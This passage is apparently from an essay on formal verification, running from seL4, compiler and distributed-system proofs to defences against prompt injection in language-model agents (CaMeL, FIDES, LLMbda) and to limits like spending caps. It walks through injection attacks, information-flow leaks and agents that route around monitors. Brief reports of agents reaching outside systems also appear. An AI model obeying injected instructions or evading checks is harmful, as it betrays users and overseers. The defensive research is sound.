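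if R(a, c) holds and the code can step from c to c′, then the specification can step from a to some a′ for which R(a′, c′) holds.

By induction, every run of the code, however long, corresponds to a run that the specification allows. The proof used an intermediate model, which a tool translated from a Haskell prototype. Later work extended the proof to the binary, the instructions the processor executes. The scheduler, the part that decides which task runs next, is described differently at each level.

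| Level | The scheduler | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | pick any task that is ready, or idle | nothing about whether users want this |
| Executable model | search the queues from highest priority to lowest | every behaviour is one the specification allows |
| C code | the same search, with pointers and arrays | every behaviour is one the model allows |
| Binary | machine instructions | the compiler preserved the meaning of the C code |

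The proof models a user program only as something that can make any change, at any step, to the memory it can access. The theorem therefore covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones, and would cover a learned policy without any analysis of its weights. Under the proof's assumptions, the kernel never crashes, every call to it eventually returns, and no malformed request can subvert it.

Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, such as that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. Work on invariants accounted for about 80% of the effort in the step from specification to model.

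Verification also uncovered 144 defects in the C code that earlier use had missed. Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 before verification began in earnest. Many of the 144 were simple mistakes with serious effects. For example, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one line of code compared the result with zero.

The kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write. Its proof took about 20, including nine spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. One later change touched less than 5% of the code but broke invariants elsewhere, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports considerable disagreement about whether such proofs are practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects.

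### What lies below the code

In 2009, Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware, cache management and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now checks the output of the compiler and linker on supported processors, so users no longer have to trust either. Some low-level parts remain outside the proof, including the start-up code, handwritten assembly and cache management, and people review these by hand.

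The project's summary on the seL4 website also lists direct memory access (DMA) among the assumptions. A network card or disk controller with DMA writes to memory without going through the processor. A misconfigured device can therefore overwrite the kernel's data even while every kernel instruction executes as the semantics prescribes. The theorem remains true but no longer applies to the situation, as when a driver brakes harder than the assumed maximum.

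### An attack from inside

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid professional attackers to test whether such guarantees hold in working vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the tests. The attackers began with an ordinary quadcopter. They connected to it in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

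Researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software. They wrote much of the new code in a language that rules out memory errors, and proved that the machine discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. The attackers had six weeks with the full source code and design documents but did not break in.

In the next round, the quadcopter's mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions, one for the security-critical code and one for an ordinary Linux system with a camera application. This round was harder for the defenders because the attackers received administrator rights inside the Linux partition and could run any software there. During a flight they destroyed the camera application, but the flight-critical functions were unaffected. A similar arrangement on Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two people, also withstood attack.

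The Linux partition was in the position that an untrusted learned policy might be in, since the defence did not depend on knowing what ran inside it. The exercise was also a form of validation, because the attackers could look for false assumptions as well as errors in the code. However, the attackers were not allowed physical access, the programme assumed correct hardware, and no proof could stop an enemy from jamming the radio link. The published account comes from the programme itself. A failure rate cannot be calculated from the six weeks without a break-in, because the 3/n rule needs independent random trials and an attacker chooses each attempt based on the last.

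### Bugs next to the proofs

Tests of verified compilers show more precisely where errors remain. Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the rest was probably at fault. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code on valid input.

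CompCert's developer had used a proof assistant to prove that the compiler's translation preserves the meaning of the source program. Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's front end, which the proof did not yet cover. One bug made the compiled program return 0 for a comparison whose correct value was 1. Partly in response, the developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

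Another problem was in CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. The compiler produced an instruction with the offset −44,432, which does not fit in the 16 bits the processor reserves for that number. The description omitted this limit because the assembler was expected to catch any violation. The assembler did catch it, so the only consequence was a failed build.

Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle section, which optimises the program and which the proof covered, despite spending about six years of processor time looking. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in that section. This is strong evidence for the value of the proof, but it does not rule out bugs. Their test generator, Csmith, did not produce strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, among other features. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that a test generator stops finding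 bugs when its biases prevent it from triggering those that remain. Csmith had apparently reached that point with GCC and LLVM, and other techniques then found large numbers of bugs in both. Regehr, who helped to write Csmith, says on his blog that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether its formal models of C and of the processor are correct.

Distributed programs run on several computers at once and communicate over a network that may lose, repeat or reorder messages. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three such programs with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, of which eleven were in or around the shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the proven part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in the verification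 tools.

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified programs' protocols, the rules by which the computers stay in agreement, although they spent more than eight months on a search that included them. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the total numbers of bugs, because the verified programs were research prototypes with far fewer features.

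The shim-layer bugs came from ordinary misunderstandings about computers. Verdi's programmers assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, but it can return only part of one, and the server then crashed. Verdi also erased its old data snapshot before saving the new one, so a crash before the save finished would lose both. Chapar's algorithm needed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can duplicate packets, so an old update could arrive a second time and overwrite a newer one.

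Another crash occurred in code that a tool had generated from a verified source. A function called itself once for every entry that a lagging server had missed, and after more than 500,000 entries it ran out of stack memory. The proof covered what the function computed but did not model its memory use.

The tools could also fail. If IronFleet's prover crashed, its build tool reported the program as verified, even if the program contained a false assertion. The distribution included incompatible library files that caused such a crash. The fault was in a few lines of code that read the verifier's output. As far as Fonseca and colleagues could tell, the verifier's logical core was sound.

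Antithesis, which sells software testing, describes a similar gap in commercial systems that use Raft, the protocol Verdi implements. Production code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions, no matter what has been proved about the protocol.

### Processor side channels

Proving secrecy requires a different kind of theorem from the one Klein and colleagues proved in 2009. The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any ready task. A scheduler that chose according to a secret bit would satisfy this rule but reveal the bit to anyone who watched which task ran. A proof of secrecy therefore has to compare two runs that differ only in the secret and show that they look the same to an observer. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in a later paper also titled *seL4*, proved a theorem of this kind for the 8,830 lines of C that implement the kernel.

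In January 2018, security researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks on processors that execute instructions before determining whether the program needs them. Suppose a program reads item i of a list only if i is less than the list's length. Under the semantics of the language, nothing happens when i is too large. However, a fast processor may start the read before the comparison finishes and use the result, which may be a password, to choose the next address to load. When the comparison fails, the processor discards both results, leaving the program's variables as the semantics requires. But the second load has left data in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can time later reads to work out which address was loaded, and from that the secret.

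Programmers had assumed that discarded instructions leave nothing behind, though few had written this assumption down. The seL4 researchers had at least noted the gap. Slides from their Australian institute, NICTA (2013), state that the secrecy theorem "doesn't cover timing channels" and requires DMA to be off. Spectre therefore did not refute the theorem, but it showed how much a user could lose through a channel the theorem excluded.

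### False assumptions and missing requirements

Chapar and IronFleet show two ways a verified program can fail its users. In Chapar, duplicated packets violated an assumption that the proof made about the layer below. IronFleet's specification omitted a requirement that many clients would expect, that the system carry out each request only once. If the network duplicates the message "add one to the counter", the counter should still rise by one. IronFleet's code filtered out duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known of the gap and that their definition of correctness did not include this property.

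Testers can check whether an assumption is false if someone has stated it. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that duplicates packets, interrupts disk writes and returns spurious errors, and together with their other tests it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Engineers can also extend the proof to more of the system, as CompCert's developer did with the front end, although there will always be an unverified layer underneath.

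A missing requirement is harder to detect, because the program satisfies everything that anyone wrote down. Fonseca and colleagues disabled random pieces of IronFleet's code and ran the verifier again. If the program still passed, the specification had not required the disabled piece. For one function, finding such a change took about 8,000 attempts on average. The method can only reveal requirements that the programmers had already met in the code but left out of the specification, so it would not find a harm that nobody had thought of.

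Spectre combines both problems. The secrecy theorem did not include timing in what an observer can see, which is a gap in the specification. Closing the gap would require a model of how long each operation takes. C does not define this, so the model would have to describe a physical processor in detail, and the proof would again depend on facts that must be measured.

### When proofs become cheap

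Language models have started to do some of the work that made verifying seL4 so laborious. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) surveys the results. VeriStruct verified nearly all the functions in 11 data-structure modules, such as linked lists and hash maps. AutoVerus was trained on machine-generated proofs that had passed automatic checks, and its proof accuracy was 3.6 times that of GPT-4o without such training. 3DGen turned the prose of internet standards into formal descriptions of 20 message formats, from which a verified compiler generates the code that reads those messages. These tasks are much smaller than an operating system, and much of the evidence comes from Lahiri's own group at Microsoft Research. Newer models have since appeared, so proofs probably take even less labour now.

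A proof assistant rejects a wrong proof no matter who wrote it, but there is no such check on a wrong specification. Lahiri argues that this has become the central bottleneck, because only the user can confirm that a specification expresses what the user meant. His example is a function that should return the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification requiring that every element of the result appear in both lists and that no element appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because it doesn't require the shared elements to appear in the result.

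An automatic test exposed the error by showing that the specification accepted corrupted answers. The test takes an example with a known answer, such as [2, 3] for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], and checks that the specification accepts that answer. It then corrupts the answer, perhaps to an empty list, and checks that the specification rejects the corrupted version. The method depends on someone supplying the right examples and on the corruptions resembling mistakes that people or models make.

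Another approach is to ask the user about the cases that matter most. TiCoder generates several candidate programs from one request, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the gain is large given that users only had to answer a few questions.

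Both approaches work best for functions whose correct output a person can recognise. Lahiri asks what a postcondition, the Q of a Hoare triple, would mean for a machine-learning pipeline or for code that reacts to events as they arrive. Someone who asks an agent to "sort out my inbox" would find it at least as hard to list the acceptable results.

### Programs nobody has modelled

A program with a formal semantics has structure that is in some respects better for safety proofs than anything in the aircraft case. The seL4 theorem holds for any user program and any number of calls to the kernel, and an outsider can check the proof with a small independent program. The proof applies only to particular versions and processors, and the seL4 project notes that not every property is proved for every configuration. The project also warns that users may expect behaviour that none of the proved properties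 covers.

This exactness applies only to programs that somebody has modelled, which can include a smart contract that keeps balances or the code that enforces an agent's permissions. But an agent on the open internet also sends requests to servers whose code it cannot see and whose owners may change that code at any time. Even if each of those programs has an exact meaning in principle, nobody can use that meaning in a proof without the source code, the version and a specification of what the program is meant to do. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs at the interface between verified code and a few hundred lines of unverified code, and an agent that browses the web interacts with unverified code on almost every page.

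An agent confined to an seL4 partition cannot overwrite a neighboring program's memory, whatever it learned in training. But if the agent has permission to send email, the kernel will pass a fraudulent invoice to the network as correctly as a genuine one. Whether the recipient pays depends on facts that the proof does not cover, and there is no formal semantics for how people respond to an agent's messages.

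## Language-model agents limited at the tools they call

A language model produces only text. When the text contains a request for an action, such as sending an email or opening a file, an ordinary program carries it out. That program is small and has exact semantics, while the model has far more weights than any verifier can analyse. Several research groups have therefore left the model unverified and tried to prove properties of the program between the model and its tools.

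Most of this work responds to prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions contained in text it was only meant to read. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of an email containing instructions for an assistant to forward all its owner's mail to a third party. The model receives the owner's request and the email as one stream of text, so it may follow either. Developers can train the model to resist such instructions, or they can scan the email for suspicious wording, but an attacker can keep rewording the email until one version works.

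### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), splits the agent into two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and documents, but it has no tools and can only return values. An interpreter runs the plan. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and evaluates a policy, written as a Python function, at every tool call.

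Suppose a user asks the agent to send the budget to the address in Dana's last email. The privileged model has not seen the email, but it can still write the plan.

| Step in the plan | Source of the value | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| fetch Dana's last email | Dana, untrusted | the user and Dana |
| ask the quarantined model for the address in it | the same email, untrusted | the user and Dana |
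| fetch the budget | the user's files | the user, Dana and Lee |
| send the budget to that address | | the policy decides |

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but that model has no tool for forwarding mail, and the plan contains no forwarding step. The instruction can only affect the value the model returns as the address.

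An attacker could exploit that by hiding a line that gives the stranger's address as Dana's. The plan would then try to send the budget to the stranger. The interpreter checks whether the recipient is allowed to read the budget. Since the stranger isn't, it blocks the call or asks the user to confirm it, the two options TechSpot describes.

The same check lets the stranger receive the budget if the budget is marked as readable by anyone. It also makes the interpreter block a legitimate message if Dana really has changed her address.

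### What the guarantee covers

Let q be the user's request and d everything untrusted that the agent reads. CaMeL aims to guarantee two things:

- The plan depends on q alone, so no value of d can add a tool call that the plan does not contain.
- A call that sends a value v to a set of recipients R goes ahead only if the policy allows it, which for confidential data means R ⊆ readers(v).

Untrusted text cannot change which actions the plan contains or cause data to be sent to forbidden recipients. It can still change the values the plan uses and determine which branch runs. For example, if the plan is to create a calendar entry when an email asks for a meeting, the sender controls whether the entry is created.

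A plan can even hand over control completely. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop with an instruction for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools to call. With policy checks off, an attack succeeded this way even though the file did not alter the plan.

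Neither guarantee depends on the model's weights, so both apply to any pair of models, just as the seL4 theorem applies to any user program. If the privileged model itself writes a harmful plan, the first guarantee does not help, because the plan was harmful before the agent read anything. The second still helps, because the interpreter checks each call whatever the reason for it. *APPA* (2026), a later system, explicitly assumes that the model may propose any tool call, which is the right assumption for a learned policy that nobody has verified.

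### Leaks in the bookkeeping

CaMeL's guarantees depend on the interpreter tracking every value correctly, and nobody has proved that it does. Garby and colleagues found several gaps. In one, a program sets a public variable "rich" to true, then sets it to false only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, that second assignment never runs, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret. The program can then email a stranger if "rich" is true, and the stranger learns that the balance is high.

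Another gap lies outside the interpreter, in the ordinary Python loop that asks for a new plan when one fails. The interpreter does not track what this loop reveals. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so a retry can leak one bit of it. A single bit would matter little, but an attacker who can trigger repeated attempts can extract the whole secret. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text made the interpreter treat it as trusted. These are software faults that a better policy would not fix.

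Their own system, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents, with a theorem about every program written in it. Like seL4's secrecy theorem, this theorem compares two runs that differ only in their secrets. If both always finish, every public output has the same probability in each. The theorem uses probabilities because language models answer at random, and it does not rule out a program revealing something by failing to finish. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof, and the interpreter that runs the agent is the same program that the theorem describes. The network connection to the language model is unverified code, and the proof represents the model as a source of text with fixed probabilities.

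In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) chose a weaker guarantee, explicit secrecy, for FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft. Explicit secrecy prevents the agent from copying a secret into a public message, but it does not cover what an observer can infer from the order or timing of tool calls or the length of network packets. The researchers argue that ruling out such inferences would be too restrictive, because the agent could hardly make a publicly visible call after reading anything private. Tallam and Miller (2025) give a direct example of such a leak in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. If the secret is a number, a loop can fetch a web page that many times, and anyone with the site's access logs can learn the number by counting the requests.

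### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. The version Costa and colleagues used has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 goals for an attacker. The attacker's instructions appear in the data the agent reads. They counted 152 successful attacks on an unprotected agent running GPT-4o. Removing tools that seemed unnecessary for each task reduced the number to 20. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on.

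The zero excludes three attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successes, which Costa and colleagues rejected after inspecting them by hand. They found that the benchmark sometimes counts an attack as successful even when the policy has blocked the call, and that some of its attack goals are actions the policy permits. A more important qualification is that they marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company labelling its own data would have no such list of future attacks.

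Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it performs about as well as an unprotected agent, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss "comparatively modest". But when Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, its policy checks cut the completion rate almost in half. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that several systems completed when not under attack.

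| System | Tasks | Checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, GPT-4o | banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | banking | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| CaMeL, two newer models | banking | 67–71% | 37.5% |
| Randori, three newer models | banking | always on | 65–75% |
| TypeGuard | Slack | 71% | 38% |

Randori is an agent written in LLMbda, and TypeGuard enforces similar policies through Haskell's type system. The models and set-ups differ, so small differences between rows mean little. Garby and colleagues were also comparing CaMeL with their own system, and they used only 16 tasks, so CaMeL's 37.5% is uncertain by about 27 percentage points either way. Still, the large drop when the checks are turned on appears in several independent systems.

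The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement about CaMeL. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. It does in 5% of the workspace tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. An agent can summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague without letting the emails influence which tools it calls, but it has to act on a file's contents to pay whatever bill it finds there.

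FIDES makes some of these tasks possible by limiting how much information untrusted text can pass to the planner. To decide whether to schedule a meeting, the planner queries a quarantined model for a yes or no. An attacker can influence that answer, but one bit is too short to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the time and the guests into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading its contents.

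Randori lets the privileged model mark a particular untrusted value as trusted in its plan, before the agent has read anything. Without this option, called endorsement, Randori's completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another. Endorsement also let through the only two successful attacks in 1,296 attempts. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The labels could not distinguish the real bill from the forged one because both came from the same untrusted source. CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks their system is meant to stop.

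Garby and colleagues also examined which part of the design stops each attack. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attacker needs a tool that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so writing the plan before reading the data is usually enough to stop the attack. Even without policy checks, only five of 622 completed attacks on CaMeL succeeded, and with checks on, none of 588 did. The checks therefore stopped few attacks on this benchmark, and they made many ordinary tasks impossible. They might matter much more against attackers who knew the system and aimed for the remaining 47 combinations. By the 3/n rule, stopping all 47 would exclude only failure rates above about 6%, and only if future attacks resembled those in the benchmark.

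Better models should reduce part of the performance loss. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o, largely because o1 handled the hidden values better. But a better model still cannot complete a task that the policy forbids. The checks also take time, and *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add warnings to it.

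### Rules about the order of actions

Labels describe data, but some harms depend on what the agent has already done. A payment may be acceptable the first time but harmful if repeated, and reading patient records may be acceptable only after the user has logged in. *APPA* combines labels with a log of completed actions that the system can add to but not delete from. A tool's rules can then require that a particular action has or has not happened. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually happen, so that a program can check CaMeL's plans before they run.

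In a system called Progent, a language model writes these rules. *CapLite* (2026) says that the model derives a policy from the user's request, a program checks the policy before every tool call, and the model may update the policy after each successful call. The check is exact, but any mistake the model makes in writing the policy becomes part of the specification.

Such mistakes are common, at least in the few studies available. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for agents. On one benchmark, 25% to 34% of the models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

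They also warn about checking one action at a time. In one study of agents that handle customer transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one unsafe action, the agents found other unsafe routes to the same goal. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax. They rate the evidence for it as weak, as they do for most of the field's main claims, because each claim rests on one or two studies. But the mechanism is plausible, since an agent that pursues a goal will try another route when one is blocked. They conclude that no existing system formally guarantees safety for whole tasks.

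### Limits that behave like conservation laws

Some limits do not require anyone to judge whether an action is good. A spending cap is the clearest case. Suppose a user gives an agent a budget B, which it can divide among any number of sub-agents. If agent i holds bᵢ and the agents have spent s in total, then

s + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = B

after every step, provided that a transfer between agents subtracts from one balance exactly what it adds to another and that a payment moves money from a balance to s. No balance may go below zero, so s can never exceed B. The proof is a short induction over the steps, and it works for any models, any prompts and any number of sub-agents. Here the total budget has the same role as the total energy of a rolling car.

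Permissions follow a slightly different law because agents can copy them. In a capability system, a program can use a resource only if it holds a token that it cannot forge. It may pass on the token or a weaker version, but it cannot create a stronger one. The permissions that the agent and its sub-agents hold therefore stay within P₀, the set that the user granted. This is an invariant, but it does not limit the number of copies of each permission. Designers therefore have to avoid treating a budget as a permission, because if an agent copied a permission to "spend up to £100" to ten sub-agents, they could spend £1,000 between them.

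A rate limit bounds an agent's tool calls much as an engine's maximum power bounds a car's energy. An agent that can make b calls at once and gains r more per hour can make at most b + rT calls in T hours, just as a car with initial energy E(0) and maximum engine power P has at most E(0) + Pt after time t. With b = 5 and r = 20, an agent can send at most 485 emails in a day and about 175,000 in a year. The limit gives people time to notice a problem, but it does not prevent one indefinitely.

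Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that such budgets should be a basic part of how engineers build agents. He says agents can invent new courses of action while running but remain bounded by their permissions, interfaces and computing power. He lists runaway resource consumption, which these limits address, among the recurring failures of deployed agents.

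All of them depend on software that keeps the accounts. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes moving some limits into hardware, where no program can change them. A circuit breaker, for example, trips when the current is too high, whatever commands the software sends. The proposal is for robots and would limit their speed, force and reach. The paper is a two-page outline of work in progress, and nobody has built the mechanisms yet.

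The same idea could extend to energy and computation, but the resulting bounds would be loose. A breaker that limits a computer to 3 kilowatts allows it about 259 million joules a day. If a model used one joule per word, it could write more than a million 200-word emails a day. The breaker also limits only one machine, so the agent could rent computing power elsewhere if it had money and a network connection.

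| Limit | What holds whatever the model does | Who can check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | total spending stays below B | the bank, from its own records | the agent finds another way to pay |
| Permissions | no agent gains a right that the user did not grant | an auditor who can inspect the system | a tool grants more than its name suggests |
| Rate limit | at most b + rT calls | the service that receives the calls | the agent opens more accounts |
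| Power limit | at most Pt joules | anyone with a meter | the agent uses another machine |

A bank can check an agent's spending cap independently because it sees the payments without having to trust the agent's software. Independent checks also support the laws of motion, although a cap, unlike the conservation of energy, can be changed by an administrator. If nobody changes it, the cap limits the agent's total spending for the agent's whole life. In that respect it is stronger than a rate limit, under which the permitted total keeps growing.

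### Harm within the limits

None of these limits measures harm. An agent with a budget of £500 can spend all of it on the wrong thing. The cap limits how much money the agent can lose directly, but not how much its actions harm other people. In a car, by contrast, physics limits the kinetic energy, which is closely related to harm because it determines how severe a crash can be.

Text can also do harm without another tool call. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing an instruction for the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. The agent follows its plan correctly, and the user never learns about the email. Tallam and Miller describe a document containing an instruction to forward the file to an outside address. If the agent repeats the instruction in its summary, an employee may forward the file, which the agent's own tools could not do. The interpreter can label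 the summary as untrusted, but its guarantees don't cover what the employee does after reading it.

Policies can also be wrong. FIDES infers who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although someone may since have shared it more widely. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company and did not test their proposals, point out that CaMeL needs a policy function for every tool. A large organisation may have hundreds of tools, and their policies may contradict each other without anyone noticing.

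Young argues that no specification of harm can be complete. He treats harm as a random variable O and the specification as a variable I, and concludes that the information they share is less than the total information in O whenever harm is ambiguous. Standard information theory establishes only that it cannot be greater. Proving that it is strictly less requires assuming that the specification leaves some cases undecided, which is most of what Young sets out to show. The assumption is reasonable for a word like "harm", but it need not hold for a narrow rule such as a spending cap.

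All of these systems also rely on their descriptions of the tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that calls classed as having no consequences need no check. But even a web search can have an effect outside the agent, since the site may record the query. *APPA* excludes faulty tools from its formal guarantee. In the tests of Randori, the bank was a set of functions written in LLMbda itself, so each tool behaved exactly as coded. Garby and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a real bank runs software that the proof does not cover and that the bank can change without notice.

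The limits also assume that the agent can reach the outside world only through its tools. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under evaluation had reached the systems of outside organisations, so the assumption that a test environment is isolated needs to be validated.

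## The search for dynamical laws in language-model behaviour

Limits on tools hold for any model, but they don't determine how an agent uses the money and permissions it has. Proving anything about that would require facts about the model itself. Its weights are fixed numbers, but nobody can derive a rule for its behaviour from billions of them. Physicists, similarly, could not track every molecule in a gas, yet they found simple laws relating its pressure, volume and temperature. Several researchers have looked for such laws in the text that language models produce.

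A dynamical law of language-model behaviour would be a structural prior on the policy rather than its environment, which makes it harder to rely on. A regularity that researchers measure in one model may disappear when the developer retrains that model. To support a safety proof, the law would have to hold across models and prompts, including untested ones.

### Detailed balance

The most ambitious proposal comes from a group of physicists in China. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, treat an agent as a process that jumps between states. A state f is everything the agent carries from one step to the next, such as a draft, a summary or a set of files. The model reads f and produces a new state g with probability P(g|f). Let π(f) be the share of its time that the agent spends in f over the long run. The process satisfies detailed balance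 if, for every pair of states,

π(f) P(g|f) = π(g) P(f|g).

The agent moves from f to g as often as from g to f. Molecules in a sealed box at a steady temperature behave this way, crossing from the left half to the right as often as they cross back.

A process can settle into a steady pattern without detailed balance, which requires each move to happen as often as its reverse. Suppose an agent revises three drafts, moving from A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 0.8 each, and in the opposite direction with probability 0.2. It spends a third of its time on each draft, but it moves from A to B four times as often as from B to A.

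When detailed balance does hold, every state has a potential, V(f) = −ln π(f), which works like a height. Dividing the two sides of the condition and taking logarithms gives

ln [P(g|f) / P(f|g)] = V(f) − V(g).

The agent is more likely to step downhill than back uphill, and the ratio depends on the difference in height. If f is 2 units higher than g, a step from f to g is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as a step from g to f.

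These differences sum to zero around a closed path. For a loop from state 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, the sum is (V₁ − V₂) + (V₂ − V₃) + (V₃ − V₁) = 0. For the agent that circles through three drafts, each step contributes ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, so the sum is about 4.16 and no assignment of heights can describe this agent. Researchers can apply this test using only the transition probabilities, without knowing π or V. The loop must include at least three states, because going from one state to another and back always gives a sum of zero.

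### Words and formulas

In the first experiment, a model received a word whose letters add up to 100 (counting A as 1 and Z as 26), such as WIZARDS or ATTITUDE, and had to produce another. Song and colleagues collected 20,000 answers from each of three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and GPT-5 Nano produced 645.

Only GPT-5 Nano's answers provided a test of the zero-sum condition. They contained 140 triplets of words with transitions in both directions between each pair, and the forward and backward sums agreed within sampling error. Claude's answers contained too few words for a test. PERSONAL, PROBLEM and DISCIPLINE each had two-way links only with ATTITUDE, so each word's height could be fitted to its own data, with no loop to check the heights against. For example, all 3,500 recorded answers from PERSONAL were ATTITUDE, but only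 31 of 3,542 answers from ATTITUDE were PERSONAL, which puts PERSONAL about 4.7 above ATTITUDE.

The second experiment used an agent that searches for a formula to fit a set of measurements. Its states are formulas, and ten language models take turns proposing new ones. In 50,228 transitions it visited 7,484 different formulas. Song and colleagues chose the heights that minimise the sum of

P(g|f) · e^(−(V(f) − V(g))/2)

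over all transitions. A step down adds little to this sum and a climb adds a lot, so the fit arranges the formulas to make likely steps run downhill. If detailed balance holds, the fit recovers the true potential. The fitted differences in height had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured logarithms of P(g|f)/P(f|g). The 620 triplets in the data also satisfied the zero-sum condition to within error.

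The fit and the comparison used the same transitions, so some correlation would appear even without a law. To estimate how much, Song and colleagues scrambled the transitions' destinations and fitted again. They also simulated the same amount of data under exact detailed balance to estimate the correlation they could expect if the law held perfectly.

| Task | Pairs of states | Scrambled | Measured | Perfect law |
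|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas, ten models | 1,317 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Words that add up to 100, GPT-5 Nano | 329 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words in S, Qwen2.5 | 240 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Numbers whose digits add up to 15, Qwen2.5 | 15 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Words with sums divisible by 10, Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Meaningless strings, GPT-5 Nano | 455 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
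| Meaningless strings, Qwen2.5 | 172 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.95 |

In the last two rows, the model guesses the next number in a random string, and its guess is used to generate the next string. Detailed balance fails in these rows, so it does not hold automatically. The formula agent follows the law almost perfectly, but the evidence from the other tasks is weaker. The result for five-letter words is not far above the result for meaningless strings, and the figure of 0.84 comes from only seven pairs.

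The test also leaves out most of the formula agent's transitions. The agent moved in both directions between about 1,400 pairs of formulas. For another 18,935 pairs, the data show movement in only one direction, usually observed just once, so Song and colleagues could check only an inequality. Detailed balance seems most likely to fail where the reverse transition is rare or impossible, but the correlation of 0.92 includes few such pairs.

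### What a potential could certify

A safety proof could use a potential V that never rises on any possible step. An agent that starts below a given height then always stays below it, which makes staying below that height an invariant. Engineers call such a V a Lyapunov function. Detailed balance is a much weaker property. If heights are finite, it implies that the agent can reverse any downward step it can take, though with lower probability.

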